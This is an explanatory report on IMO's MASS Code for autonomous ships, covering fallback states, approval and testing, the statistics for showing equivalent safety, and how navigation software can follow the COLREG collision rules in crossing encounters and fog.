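Cars have a fairly simple fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the car industry's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* explains that, under one international standard, an automated car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre or hands over to a person as soon as it reaches the edge of its design domain. A ship has more options because it can continue in a degraded state, but it is harder to stop.

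A ship without power does not stay where it is. Wind and current move it, often sideways, and a loaded ship can run on for a long way after its engine stops. Its options are all conditional:

- Slowing down gives everyone more time, but a slow ship in a busy lane forces others to overtake, and at very low speed the rudder works poorly.
- Holding position takes thrusters strong enough to resist the wind and current, which few cargo ships have.
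- Anchoring can last for days, but it requires shallow enough water, a seabed that holds, and no cables or traffic underneath or around the ship.
- Steering for open water gets the ship away from land and traffic, but only if its engine, rudder and lookout still work.

The Code does not choose among these, but under paragraph 23.2.5 software or a remote operator should be able to activate the anchoring gear in a fallback state, and under paragraph 24.2.4 the ship should have enough electrical power to maintain one. If a ship has several fallback states, the Record should give the order in which the ship tries them. Under paragraph 8.4.4, a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk, though the Code's definition of such a risk, one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, is not very helpful.

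Even so, the Code's test for a fallback state is stricter than choosing the least bad option. DNV GL's earlier work for EMSA used the term "minimum risk condition" for a state that poses the least risk to life, the environment and property. In a storm, the least risky state may still be unacceptable. Under the Code, an owner who finds no tolerable fallback state for some place or season should keep the ship out of it.

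Øie also recommended that a ship always have at least one fallback state available, and that the system that triggers it be separate from the main navigation system. The Code calls for independent layers of protection in general, but chapter 8 does not specify a separate trigger for fallback states. That seems a weakness, because faulty navigation software is one of the main reasons to have a fallback state.

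*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a design with this separation. A main processor runs sophisticated software while a simpler back-up monitors it. If the main processor sends its data too slowly, or gives orders that could cause danger, the back-up cuts power to it, steers for the nearest safe point and notifies the control station. But the simpler program then has to get the ship through the same traffic. It also has to recognise dangerous orders, and recognising those is much of what made the main software complicated.

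Christensen and colleagues tried a different approach for the short gap between an alarm and a human taking control. They object to simply stopping because it is not always possible and can increase the risk. After an alarm, their software marks up to 15 short, straight paths across open water on the camera image. An AI model that interprets images and text chooses one of them or holds position. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until an operator takes over by joystick.

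On 40 harbour scenes, with hazards such as divers' flags, people in the water and fires, the models' choices agreed with human judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and took the vessel further from the fires. A run on the water showed that the system worked end to end. However, the test vessel was a small research craft that started from rest in a sheltered harbour, and about half the scenes were photographs that the researchers had altered with AI. When the model fails to answer, the system holds position by default, which the test vessel could do but a loaded container ship in a current usually cannot.

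Failures are hardest to handle in a busy strait. If a ship there loses its link to shore but its sensors work, it should probably continue at a moderate speed, since stopping would obstruct the lane. If it loses its sensors but the link works, continuing is much more dangerous, and a remote operator might slow it or find somewhere to anchor. If it loses both, there may be no good option, so it is sensible to deal with that case in the envelope, where the flag State can limit the traffic in which the ship may sail without a crew or require a crew for that phase.

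Losing the link also cuts the ship off from the people who could help. Under section 16.4.1, navigation software should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, so if the fallback state involves going somewhere else, the master must have approved the alternative before departure. Under paragraph 8.4.5, the ship should also be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. It can't do that over a dead link, so a second, independent link is close to essential.

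A link that an attacker controls is worse than a dead one because the ship still receives orders. Paragraph 12.4.3 calls for a separate mechanism to cut off a compromised centre. The ship then enters a fallback state or passes to another control location, and the centre can reconnect only after somebody has verified that it is secure.

The Record might contain the following entry for the invented container ship. The fallback state begins after 60 seconds without contact on either link while nobody is on board. At 14 knots, the ship covers about 430 metres in that time. The software then slows the ship to 6 knots, continues to avoid other vessels, broadcasts the ship's situation by radio and heads for the nearest of several anchorages that the master approved before departure, where the ship anchors and waits. To end the fallback state, the master restores contact, checks the ship's position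 and the traffic, and approves the rest of the voyage. If a radar fails on the way to the anchorage, the contingency plan applies. The ship anchors at once if the water is shallow enough, and the company sends a tug.

If the ship loses human control nine nautical miles from the nearest anchorage, it takes 90 minutes to get there. If the certificate lists the fallback state as "at anchor", the ship spends those 90 minutes outside its envelope and not yet in a fallback state, which is very close to the Code's definition of an unsafe state. If the certificate lists "proceeding slowly to an approved anchorage, then anchored", the ship enters the fallback state within minutes. The second wording is better, but it requires the owner to demonstrate that the software can avoid collisions for 90 minutes without the human who was there to supervise it.

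### All four degrees on one voyage

This ship would be hard to label under IMO's old scale, because its degree would change several times a day if the scale were applied to each row of the table. The ship is degree one when the sailors cast off, since they do the work themselves. It is degree two when a remote operator steers it out of the harbour with a master on the bridge. In open water it is degree four, because software makes the decisions. If traffic builds up and a remote operator takes over, it drops to degree three.

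At the second port, the ship operates at two degrees of autonomy at once. A remote operator steers it with nobody on board, which is degree three, while the mooring software works by itself, which is degree four.

If the whole ship were rated by the highest of these degrees, it would count as "fully autonomous", although a person steers it into and out of port. Rating it by the lowest would group it with ordinary crewed ships, although nobody is on board for most of the voyage.

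The scale is most misleading when something goes wrong. If the link fails while a remote operator is steering the ship through heavier traffic, software has to make every decision, so the failure moves the ship from degree three to degree four, the top of the scale. In the Record, the same failure triggers a fallback state with a speed limit and a list of approved anchorages.

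## How is an autonomous ship shown to be as safe as a crewed one?

A speed limit and a list of approved anchorages protect people only if the ship actually slows down and reaches an anchorage. Before signing, the flag State needs evidence that the ship will do this and a standard for judging that evidence. Paragraph 6.2 sets the standard at the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". IMO repeats the phrase in the preamble, the objectives and the chapter on risk assessment, but never quantifies it.

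### What counts as equally safe

Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, calls equivalence perhaps the most important concept in the Code, because it rules out a lower safety standard for ships with few or no people on board. The difficulty in showing equivalence is knowing what to measure.

A statistician would compare accident rates, and autonomous ships would pass if they had no more collisions, groundings and fires per year of service than crewed ships. A lawyer might instead compare autonomous ships with what the rules require of a conventional ship. This test is stricter because real crews sometimes break the rules. For example, the rules require a proper lookout at all times, but officers sometimes fall asleep on watch. The resulting collisions count in the accident statistics for crewed ships, but they are not part of what is expected of a conventional ship.

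The approval process is closer to the lawyer's comparison. The applicant and the flag State derive their criteria from part II and the goals of part III, together with a risk assessment. They follow the main principles of IMO's general guidelines for approving alternatives and equivalents to its rules. The applicant does not have to predict how many accidents the ship will have.

It is also unclear whose safety counts. An uncrewed ship has no crew to lose, so its owner could argue that even if it hits fishing boats slightly more often than a crewed ship does, it will cause fewer deaths overall. Paragraph 7.1 seems to support this argument, since it lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not to people on other vessels. Paragraph 9.1 does cover human life and other ships, so the argument ought to fail. A careful flag State would still compare the risk to people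 on other vessels separately, because they are no safer when the ship that hits them has no crew.

### From first design to final approval

Chapter 6 and annex 1 divide the approval process into five steps. The applicant, termed the "submitter" in the Code, will usually be an owner or a shipyard.

1. In preliminary design development, the applicant writes the concept of operations, a first outline of the design and a high-level risk assessment that picks out the functions most critical to safety. The applicant also drafts an "approval basis".
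2. In preliminary design approval, the applicant assesses the risks of every function that software or remote operators affect, allocates tasks between people and machines, lists the rules the ship cannot follow as written, and plans the tests. By the end, the design should be settled enough for the two sides to fix performance criteria that a test can check.
3. In the testing step, the applicant carries out the plan, by simulation and at full scale, and reports the results.
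4. For final approval, the applicant links each test report to the relevant item of the plan, summarises why the unusual arrangements are equivalent to the usual ones, and states that the ship complies. The applicant also proposes what surveyors should inspect in future.
5. In operation, the conditions agreed during approval continue to apply, and some changes to the ship reopen the earlier steps.

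Annex 1 never defines the approval basis but refers to the requirements in it, so the approval basis seems to be the list of requirements the ship has to satisfy. IMO expects this list to change significantly during the approval process, and section 6.3 allows the steps of that process to overlap. So if a ship fails a test, the applicant can repair the ship or ask the flag State to relax the requirement.

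It is sometimes right to relax a requirement after a failed test. For example, an early draft might require cameras to identify a small boat at three nautical miles when the ship could comfortably stop or turn within one. But an applicant who has already paid for the cameras will find that argument persuasive even if it is unsound. Annex 1 strongly recommends being highly transparent with the flag State and with any outside organisation that checks the tests. A flag State would do well to go further and list every requirement it loosened after a failed test, with the reason.

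### Searching for hazards

Under chapter 7, the applicant can assess the risks of the ship as a whole or of one function at a time. In the second case, the applicant also has to consider how the failure of each function would affect the others. IMO lists several suitable methods, including RBAT, an assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

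STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst takes each order that a person or program can give and asks how giving it, or not giving it, could be dangerous. The invented container ship from the previous section has software that slows it to 8 knots when fog blinds the cameras. That order can go wrong in four ways:

- The software never gives it, and the ship carries on at 14 knots with a poor lookout.
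- The software gives it when slowing down is itself dangerous, because a large ship is following close behind in a narrow lane.
- The software gives it too late, because the fog thickened gradually and no single camera image looked much worse than the last.
- The software cancels it too soon, in a clear patch between two banks of fog.

The analyst then works out how each could come about. In the last case, the cameras may correctly report good visibility for half a minute, and the software may correctly follow a rule to speed up when visibility is good. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would miss this problem. The remedy is a new requirement, perhaps that visibility stay good for ten minutes before the ship speeds up. This goes into the test plan, because paragraph 7.10 calls for the applicant to verify that each remedy works.

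STPA produces a list of dangerous orders but doesn't estimate how often any of them will happen. It can make a ship safer, but by itself it can't show that the ship is as safe as another one.

An applicant might quantify safety using the independent layers of protection in paragraph 7.9. Suppose the collision-avoidance software and the remote operator each miss a dangerous vessel once in 100 encounters, and a separate close-range alarm fails once in 100. If these failures are independent, all three happen together once in a million encounters.

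The safety layers may not be independent, because heavy rain could degrade the radar that feeds all of them. If that happens in one encounter in 1,000, the ship is about a thousand times more dangerous than multiplying the layers' failure probabilities suggests, and a fourth layer fed by the same radar would hardly help. It would probably be most useful for the flag State to ask what the layers have in common.

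### Tests at sea and in simulation

The test plan covers verification, which checks that a system meets its technical requirements at some stage of development, and validation, which checks that it is safe and effective in real operations. Under annex 1, the plan should consider high-risk functions, cybersecurity, fallback states, wrong or unexpected inputs, and how systems react to faults. For the invented ship, a test crew might cut both links to shore, feed the software a false position for another vessel, or switch off a radar halfway through a turn. The plan should also ensure that the tests add no new hazards. Remote operators should take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified.

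Annex 1 allows simulation as an element of testing, and recommends simulations or model tests before the control system is tested at full scale. But simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) notes that ships, unlike cars, are difficult to test with full-scale physical prototypes, which is why it also uses simulation during design. The first full-scale test will therefore often be on the ship that the owner means to put into service.

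Applicants still want to use simulation because testing at sea takes so long. If a ship enters its fallback state correctly 30 times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 successes in a row. At four trials a day, that is 75 days at sea to test one kind of failure, with no control over the weather. A computer could run 300 trials in an afternoon, including near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage at sea.

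The waves, other ships and captains' mistakes in a simulator all come from a model, so the software may do well only against the mistakes the modeller thought of. A sensible plan would run most trials in simulation and use sea trials to check the simulator. The crew could run some of the same encounters in both and compare the ship's tracks. Where the tracks differ, the 300 simulated successes are much weaker evidence of safety. IMO's rule protects the sea trials but sets no minimum for them, so a flag State could accept a single uneventful voyage.

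### Provisional certificates

The flag State wants full-scale tests before it certifies a new ship, but the ship needs a certificate before it can sail. Section 5.5 therefore lets the flag State issue a provisional certificate once the applicant has tested the individual systems, the flag State has accepted any simulation results, and the design documents are up to date.

A provisional certificate lets a ship operate while it is being tested, but only for a set period and in a set area. The flag State sets both based on the applicant's plan, and the Code has no maximum for either. Paragraph 6.4.3 calls for extra protection during this stage, such as running the ship in a different mode from the final design. For example, an owner who plans to leave the bridge empty might keep officers on it during the tests.

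Keeping officers on the bridge during the trial is clearly the right precaution, but it complicates the evidence. If the officers prevent three collisions, the ship's accident record is clean, but that record reflects the software and the officers together, and the trial has not tested the ship without them. The flag State therefore needs to know how many times the officers stepped in, with an honest judgement each time of what would have happened if they had not been there.

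According to IMO, some delegations at the May session were unsure whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue provisional certificates, and one view was that the Code should settle this before adoption. The adopted text makes the flag State responsible for issuing them, though the test area may lie off another country's coast, and that country would bear much of the risk. IMO also has 2019 interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships. Its working group on the Code considered a proposal to review them but decided that this was outside its remit.

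### What happens when the ship changes

After the initial survey, surveyors return on the same schedule as for the ship's SOLAS certificates. At annual and intermediate surveys they inspect and test the autonomous functions as appropriate, and look at the systems' operational records. These records may be incomplete, because paragraph 9.10.2 requires a ship to store its logged data for only 30 days. A company that kept only the minimum would have discarded about eleven months of data by the next annual survey. A flag State can require a longer period, and probably should for an autonomous ship.

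Surveyors also come back after major repairs or modifications to autonomous or remote systems. Examples in paragraph 5.2.2.4 include a change to the concept of operations, a repair after a serious failure, and a software update that may affect "the compatibility, security and stability" of any software system.

That last example would miss an update that halved the distance at which the ship passes other vessels but didn't affect compatibility, security or stability. The list is not exhaustive, so a flag State could still treat such an update as a major modification, but the company or its software supplier will usually be the first to decide whether to report it. Under paragraph 8.2.5, the concept of operations should be re-evaluated after any software change, which would catch the new passing distance if the people doing the re-evaluation were looking for it.

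Under paragraph 6.4.2, if a change in the assumptions behind an approval alters the concept of operations, the applicant should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO's example is a remote operations centre whose operators have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second, nothing on board the first ship has changed, but the operators must now divide their attention between the two.

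### What ships in service have shown

Japan has the most developed group of certified ships. The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, launched its MEGURI 2040 programme in 2020 and wants autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040. In early 2022, five groups of companies made demonstration voyages with six vessels, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. The second stage uses four vessels and two remote operations centres. All four vessels have passed inspection by Japan's transport ministry, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026) and Weathernews, a project participant.

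| Ship | Type | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 gross tonnage | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island, 70 minutes | December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, 5,689 gross tonnage | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship | Hitachi to Kushiro, about 1,600 km round trip | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship | Coastal | 25 March 2026 |

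According to The Nippon Foundation, the ministry certified the ships under Japan's 2024 standards for unmanned shipping, so the MASS Code was not used. The code would not have covered the ferry, which carries up to 500 passengers. It would not normally cover the other three ships either, because they sail between Japanese ports and chapter I of SOLAS is for ships on international voyages. The Japanese classification society ClassNK has separately given Genbu a notation for its autonomous navigation system, according to MarineLink (2026).

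The project describes the ferry's technology as equivalent to "Level 4". The Nippon Foundation (2025) explains that a ship at this level can sail itself without human help, but only inside a particular area and under set conditions. This resembles the car industry's level 4 and is unrelated to IMO's old degree four. The label doesn't specify how much of each crossing the software handles or in what conditions, which is the information a safety comparison needs most. A ferry could qualify if software ran all of every crossing, or if it ran only the middle 20 minutes on calm days while officers did the rest.

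Slides from the DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), a Japanese group working on the MEGURI 2040 project, use better terms for this, dividing operation into five states according to how much work and attention each requires from a person.

| State | Hands | Eyes | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Off | Off | Off |
| Autonomous, with occasional awareness | Off | Off | On |
| Autonomous, with a person approving actions | Off | On | On |
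| Track control | Off or on | On | On |
| Manual | On | On | On |

The slides put the first two states at the same level, AL4, on the Lloyd's Register scale, although one requires somebody to stay aware of the ship and the other does not. A log of each ship's hours in each state, with the reason for every switch to a lower row, would show how much of a voyage the software handled and how often it needed help. The ministry's certificate shows that inspectors accepted the system, but it can't show how the system performed in its first thousand hours of service.

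Companies often aim at something other than safety data. MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026) describes a project, joined by ClassNK, that uses the autonomous navigation system of South Korea's Samsung Heavy Industries on a commercial ship operated by Evergreen. The partners want to verify savings in fuel and greenhouse gases. If the system does save fuel, more owners will buy it and more ships will eventually generate safety data, but a route that burns less fuel is not necessarily safer. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, most recent ventures in AI navigation have aimed only to assist the people on the bridge. Russia sent IMO a paper for the May session on its experience with autonomous ships under its own flag.

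### How many accident-free years would be enough

If accidents happen independently at a steady rate of r per ship-year (one ship in service for one year), the chance of having none in n ship-years is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n ship-years without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Showing parity this way requires n to be three times the average interval between accidents on comparable crewed ships. That interval depends heavily on what counts as an accident, since ships scrape quays far more often than they sink. The rates in this table are illustrative.

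| Assumed rate for crewed ships | Accident-free ship-years needed | Time for a fleet of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 20 ship-years | 60 | 15 years |
| 1 accident in 100 ship-years | 300 | 75 years |
| 1 accident in 1,000 ship-years | 3,000 | 750 years |

By early December 2026, the four Japanese ships had accumulated at most a little over three ship-years, assuming continuous service after they passed inspection. If they had no accidents in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of almost one accident per ship per year, a rate no shipowner would accept. By July 2030, when IMO hopes to adopt the binding Code, the same ships could have about 17 ship-years without an accident, which would lower the limit to about one accident per ship every six years.

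Counting voyages makes the record sound more impressive without adding information. The ferry makes four round trips a day, or about 2,900 crossings a year. A year without an accident would show with 95% confidence that the risk of an accident is below about one in 970 crossings, which still allows an average of about three accidents a year.

An accident-free record in a small fleet does little to rule out even a very high accident rate. If autonomous ships were ten times as dangerous as crewed ones (the middle row of the table), four of them would still have a 67% chance of going a year without an accident.

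The test would also nearly always fail autonomous ships that are exactly as safe as crewed ones. In that row, such ships would have only a 5% chance of going 300 ship-years without an accident, and one accident raises the requirement to about 474 ship-years. A fairer test would allow some accidents and set a margin, as medical researchers do when they check that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If flag States required evidence only that the accident rate of autonomous ships was at most 50% higher than that of crewed ships, an equally safe fleet would have roughly a four-in-five chance of providing it after 3,000 ship-years, during which it would have around 30 accidents.

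All these figures assume that the ships and their software stay the same. If a supplier changes the collision-avoidance software twice a year, evidence from the old version probably shouldn't count in full for the new one. Adding ships helps only if they run similar systems in similar waters, in which case 75 ships would reach 300 ship-years in four years.

So before the binding Code is due, nobody can use accident counts to show that serious accidents are no more frequent on autonomous ships than on crewed ones. Regulators will have to rely on engineering arguments and on more frequent events that give some warning of accidents. Approvals can still be reasonable on this basis, since a crewed ship of a novel design also sails before anyone has accident statistics for it. But its crew can improvise if the design turns out to have a flaw, while on an autonomous ship the flaw may be in the system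 that would have to improvise.

### What the experience-building phase has to collect

IMO's experience-building phase is supposed to supply the missing evidence. IMO used similar phases for its rules on ballast water and underwater noise. The plan for this one has separate strands for collecting data, analysing it and writing the binding Code. The road map attached to the May report schedules four data summaries and one comprehensive report. It also provides for an assessment of whether the binding Code is mature enough, with the option of changing the date it takes effect.

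Several governments and industry bodies sent proposals for the framework to the May session. South Korea suggested a three-stage process modelled on the one for ballast water, and Japan suggested a standard feedback form. One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data collection and strict timelines. Delegations asked for an evidence-based phase that would not be too burdensome and would allow for the limited capacity of developing maritime nations. IACS (2026) also supports the phase, and regards the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships.

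In *IMO’s Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, Shahbakhsh gives the most detailed account of the data to collect. Shahbakhsh would have the report on each experience record whether the ship was in open water, a channel or a port, which mode it was using and for how long, and whether it was on trial or in commercial service. The report should also record where the master, crew and remote operators were, whether control was shared, transferred or unclear, and whether conditions were normal or the ship was already in trouble. Shahbakhsh would include near misses, unsafe states and failed transfers of control, and let operators describe in their own words what went wrong.

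This list responds to a fear that the evidence will come mostly from promotional trials in highly controlled conditions. That fear seems realistic. A company that adopts a voluntary code has usually invested in the technology, and its reports will go to officials who are deciding how strictly to regulate it. IMarEST's *MASS Code* quotes Panos Stavrakakis, co-chair of the institute's autonomous ship group, as expecting that "momentum will be slow". With few ships under the Code, a handful of favourable reports could make up most of the data.

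Counting frequent events can partly make up for having a small fleet. If people had to take over from the software once a week on each of four ships, a year would bring about 200 cases, enough to notice if an update made interventions a quarter more common. But the count also depends on the operators. A nervous one may step in when the software is managing well, and a bored one may fail to step in when it isn't. A report that gives only the total will make the nervous operator's ship look worse than the bored operator's.

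The hours in each mode and place matter as much as the events. Suppose crewed ships spend a fifth of their time near port and have four-fifths of their accidents there. Their accident rate in open water is then a quarter of their overall rate. If software runs a ship only in open water and matches the crewed ships' overall rate, it looks as safe as a crew but has four times a crew's accident rate in the same waters. Owners have good reasons to use autonomy where sailing is easiest, so nearly all the early data will have this bias.

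It would help to add the software version in use to Shahbakhsh's list of fields. Without it, analysts can't tell whether a run of near misses involved the current system or one the supplier has since replaced.

The reporting template also needs to cover some crewed ships. An autonomous ship can log every close encounter automatically, while a crewed ship may report only those an officer thinks worth writing down. The autonomous ship would then seem to have far more near misses even if it sailed more carefully. IMO could avoid this by asking a few owners to fit the same logging equipment to conventional ships on the same routes. Those owners would have to agree to have their officers' mistakes counted, which some may find hard to accept.

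## Can a machine follow collision rules written for sailors?

It will take years to collect enough accident data to show whether autonomous ships are safe, so a flag State has to judge collision-avoidance software largely by how well it follows COLREG, the 1972 rules for preventing collisions. A program can follow these rules fairly well when two ships meet alone in clear weather. It has more trouble in crowded water, in fog, or when the other ship makes a mistake, because COLREG relies on a sailor's judgement in those cases instead of giving the numerical limits a program needs.

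### One crossing encounter

Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, traces the basic manoeuvre for avoiding collisions to 1840, when Trinity House in London drew up a rule that steam vessels on crossing courses should turn to starboard (right) and pass each other on the port (left) side.

Suppose the invented container ship is heading north at 14 knots in clear weather, with its software in control. Another cargo ship is heading west at 14 knots, and both are six nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. The other ship is to the north-east, about 8.5 miles away. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in about 26 minutes.

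Sailors traditionally notice this by taking repeated compass bearings. Under Rule 7, which OpenJurist's *Conduct of Vessels in Any Condition of Visibility* reproduces in its American inland version, a risk of collision exists if the bearing "does not appreciably change". COLREG gives no figure for "appreciably". Here the bearing stays at exactly north-east. But if the other ship were going to pass a full mile clear, its bearing would shift by only about three degrees while the distance fell from 8.5 miles to six, which takes more than seven minutes. If it were going to pass a quarter of a mile away, the shift would be under one degree.

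A program would normally skip the bearings and calculate the closest approach. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to the program's own ship and **v** is the relative velocity, the ships are closest after a time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², when the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. The calculation is easy if both ships hold their course and speed, but somebody still has to decide how small a distance counts as a risk.

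Under Rule 15, when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid crossing ahead if it can. Here, that is the container ship. Rule 16 calls for it to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear", which usually means turning to starboard and passing behind. The other, called the "stand-on" ship, has to keep its course and speed so that the container ship can predict where it will be.

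Under Rule 8, the ship should manoeuvre in ample time, and the change should be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. If two ships of equal speed are on a collision course and one turns by θ at a distance R, they pass R × sin(θ/2) apart, ignoring the time the turn takes. That gives the container ship these options.

| Distance between the ships | Time left | Turn needed to pass 1 mile clear | Turn needed to pass 2 miles clear |
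|---|---|---|---|
| 8 miles | 24 minutes | 14° | 29° |
| 6 miles | 18 minutes | 19° | 39° |
| 4 miles | 12 minutes | 29° | 60° |
| 3 miles | 9 minutes | 39° | 84° |

The general guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, is two miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters, according to Porathe. Even with the distance fixed, the table leaves a choice of when to turn and how sharply. A 14-degree turn at eight miles is early, but an officer on the other bridge might not notice it. An 84-degree turn at three miles would be obvious, though hardly early. An experienced officer picks something in between without calculating it, but a programmer has to specify the angle and distance.

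Software is also prone to making a succession of small alterations, which Rule 8 warns against. A program that recalculates the most efficient safe course every second will tend to turn the ship a degree at a time, and nobody on the other ship can tell whether it is giving way. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that COLREG's 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging compliance, and that modern optimisation methods do not necessarily produce compliant manoeuvres. Compliant manoeuvres usually take extra fuel and time, so a programmer has to build compliance in.

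### When the other ship should give way and doesn't

If the other ship approaches from the west instead, it is on the container ship's port side and has to give way. Under Rule 17, the container ship's duty then changes as the ships get closer. At first it must hold its course and speed. It may act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, but it should avoid turning to port if it can, because the other ship is likely to be turning that way too. It must act once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

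The word "apparent" is hard for a program to apply. A ship that has not turned at five miles may be ignoring the rules, or its officer may intend to turn at four. The ships are closing at about 20 knots, so a mile takes three minutes. If the container ship's software treats five miles as the limit and the officer did intend to turn at four, it starts to manoeuvre three minutes before the turn it should have waited for. If it waits until two miles, it has six minutes left, and the container ship takes a while to respond to its rudder.

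The point at which the container ship must act is easier to define mathematically, as the last moment when the other ship could still avoid a collision by its own manoeuvre. But that depends on how tightly the other ship can turn, how heavily it is loaded and how quickly its engine responds, and the software can only estimate these from the length and type that large ships broadcast. If its estimate of that point were off by half a mile, the container ship would act 90 seconds too early or too late.

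Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse a ship that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and a ship may have to depart from those rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe observes that a ship that has an accident has quite probably broken one half of Rule 2 or the other. COLREG gives no distance or time at which a ship should stop following the ordinary rules, so a program would have to estimate, for each possible manoeuvre, whether obeying them has become more dangerous than disobeying them.

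Ordinary practice also varies from place to place. An officer of the Stena Carisma, a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at over 30 knots, told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved, because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. Suppose COLREG requires the container ship to give way to such a ferry. The ship turns, but the ferry turns too, because its officers always keep clear of other vessels. Local sailors would expect this, but a program might be written to assume that the ferry will hold its course.

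Porathe suggests that programmers could learn what "early" and "substantial" mean locally from recorded ship positions, by measuring how much space navigators keep around their ships in a particular area. This is a sensible starting point, but many small boats do not broadcast their positions, and the records show what ships did, whether or not it was good seamanship. In the Norwegian waters planned for the trials of the container ship Yara Birkeland, traffic controllers intervened 623 times in 2015 to ask for a change from a planned route, so a program trained on those tracks would learn partly from ships that controllers had to correct.

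### Lookout and fog

Rule 5 in IMO's *COLREG* (2026) requires ships to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by all other appropriate means, at all times. An engineer would need to know which objects the system has to detect, how far away, in what weather, and how often it may miss one, but the word "proper" doesn't specify any of this.

An autonomous ship has to identify other vessels as well as detect them, and ships show what they are by lights at night and by black shapes hung in the rigging by day. If an ordinary cargo ship approaches a container ship from its port side, the container ship holds its course. If the approaching vessel is a trawler with its nets out, the container ship has to give way. At night, the difference may be a green light above a white one. If the camera detects the vessel but misreads its lights, the software will do the opposite of what it should.

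Ships also signal by sound. One short blast of the whistle means that a ship is turning to starboard, and at least five mean that it doubts the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. An officer who hears five blasts will look up, but most autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret sounds or radio calls. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* notes this limitation and adds that the MASS Code sets no standard for interpreting them. However, paragraph 16.4.2 calls for the system to monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation", and a strict flag State could reasonably insist that this includes the whistle.

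The law is also unsettled on whether a camera's view counts as sight. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) reports that American courts have considered one ship "in sight" of another only when it is observed with the human eye, and have refused to accept radar. Infrared cameras fall somewhere between the human eye and radar. Most legal scholars who have written on the question think technology can satisfy the lookout rule, but the courts may disagree.

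The question matters most in fog, because Rule 19 replaces the crossing rules when ships in or near restricted visibility are not in sight of one another. Neither ship is then the stand-on ship, so each must take avoiding action in ample time if it detects the other by radar alone and finds a risk of collision. COLREG defines restricted visibility by its causes, such as fog, mist and falling snow, and gives no distance.

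A program therefore has to decide which set of rules applies to each vessel around it. Suppose the container ship is in clear air and another ship is coming out of a fog bank on its port side. The container ship's infrared camera detects the hull, so its software concludes that the ships are in sight of each other and holds its course. The officer on the other ship sees only fog and a radar echo, and applies Rule 19. Holding course works if the officer turns to starboard in good time, but fails if the officer is counting on the container ship to turn as well. Porathe proposes comparing the radar with the ordinary camera, since a vessel that appears on one and not the other is probably hidden. To choose the right rules, the software has to work out what a person on the other bridge can see, which may be less than its own sensors detect.

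Rule 19 also requires a "safe speed" but gives no number. A natural reading is that a ship should be able to stop within the range of visibility. Porathe notes that ships regularly sail when the bridge crew cannot see their own bow. A program that followed the natural reading would keep its ship far slower than the traffic around it, but matching the traffic's speed would probably break the rule.

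### What the Code adds

Section 16.2 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* calls for a MASS to comply with COLREG, with no exceptions for software. Paragraph 16.4.3 then calls for the navigation system to provide a means of acting in accordance with COLREG, and attaches three expected performances:

- Decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits.
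- The ship bases any avoiding action on an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to remove it.
- The action does not create another situation with an intolerable risk to the MASS, other ships or the marine environment.

None of the three contains a number. The third is the most useful addition, because COLREG's give-way and stand-on duties deal with ships two at a time, and a turn that clears one ship can endanger another. Porathe gives the example of traffic off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, where giving way to one ship could set off a chain of further conflicts.

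None of the three expected performances in paragraph 16.4.3 mentions which ship gives way. Read literally, the paragraph could be satisfied by software that avoided everything promptly and safely, on whichever side was convenient. Section 16.2 closes this gap by applying COLREG as a whole, so the three performances alone are not enough for a surveyor to check.

### Should the rules change?

IMO's scoping exercise concluded that COLREG should remain the reference point and keep as much of its content as possible. According to Marine Link, the exercise also concluded that IMO should develop interpretations or equivalents for automated ships with seafarers on board, and amend COLREG for autonomous ships without them. The Code instead applies COLREG unchanged to both kinds of ship. IMO's report of the May 2026 session records no decision against amending the rules and no debate about special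 lights, so the question seems to have lapsed without a vote. It may come up again, since the sub-committee responsible for navigation will help revise the Code.

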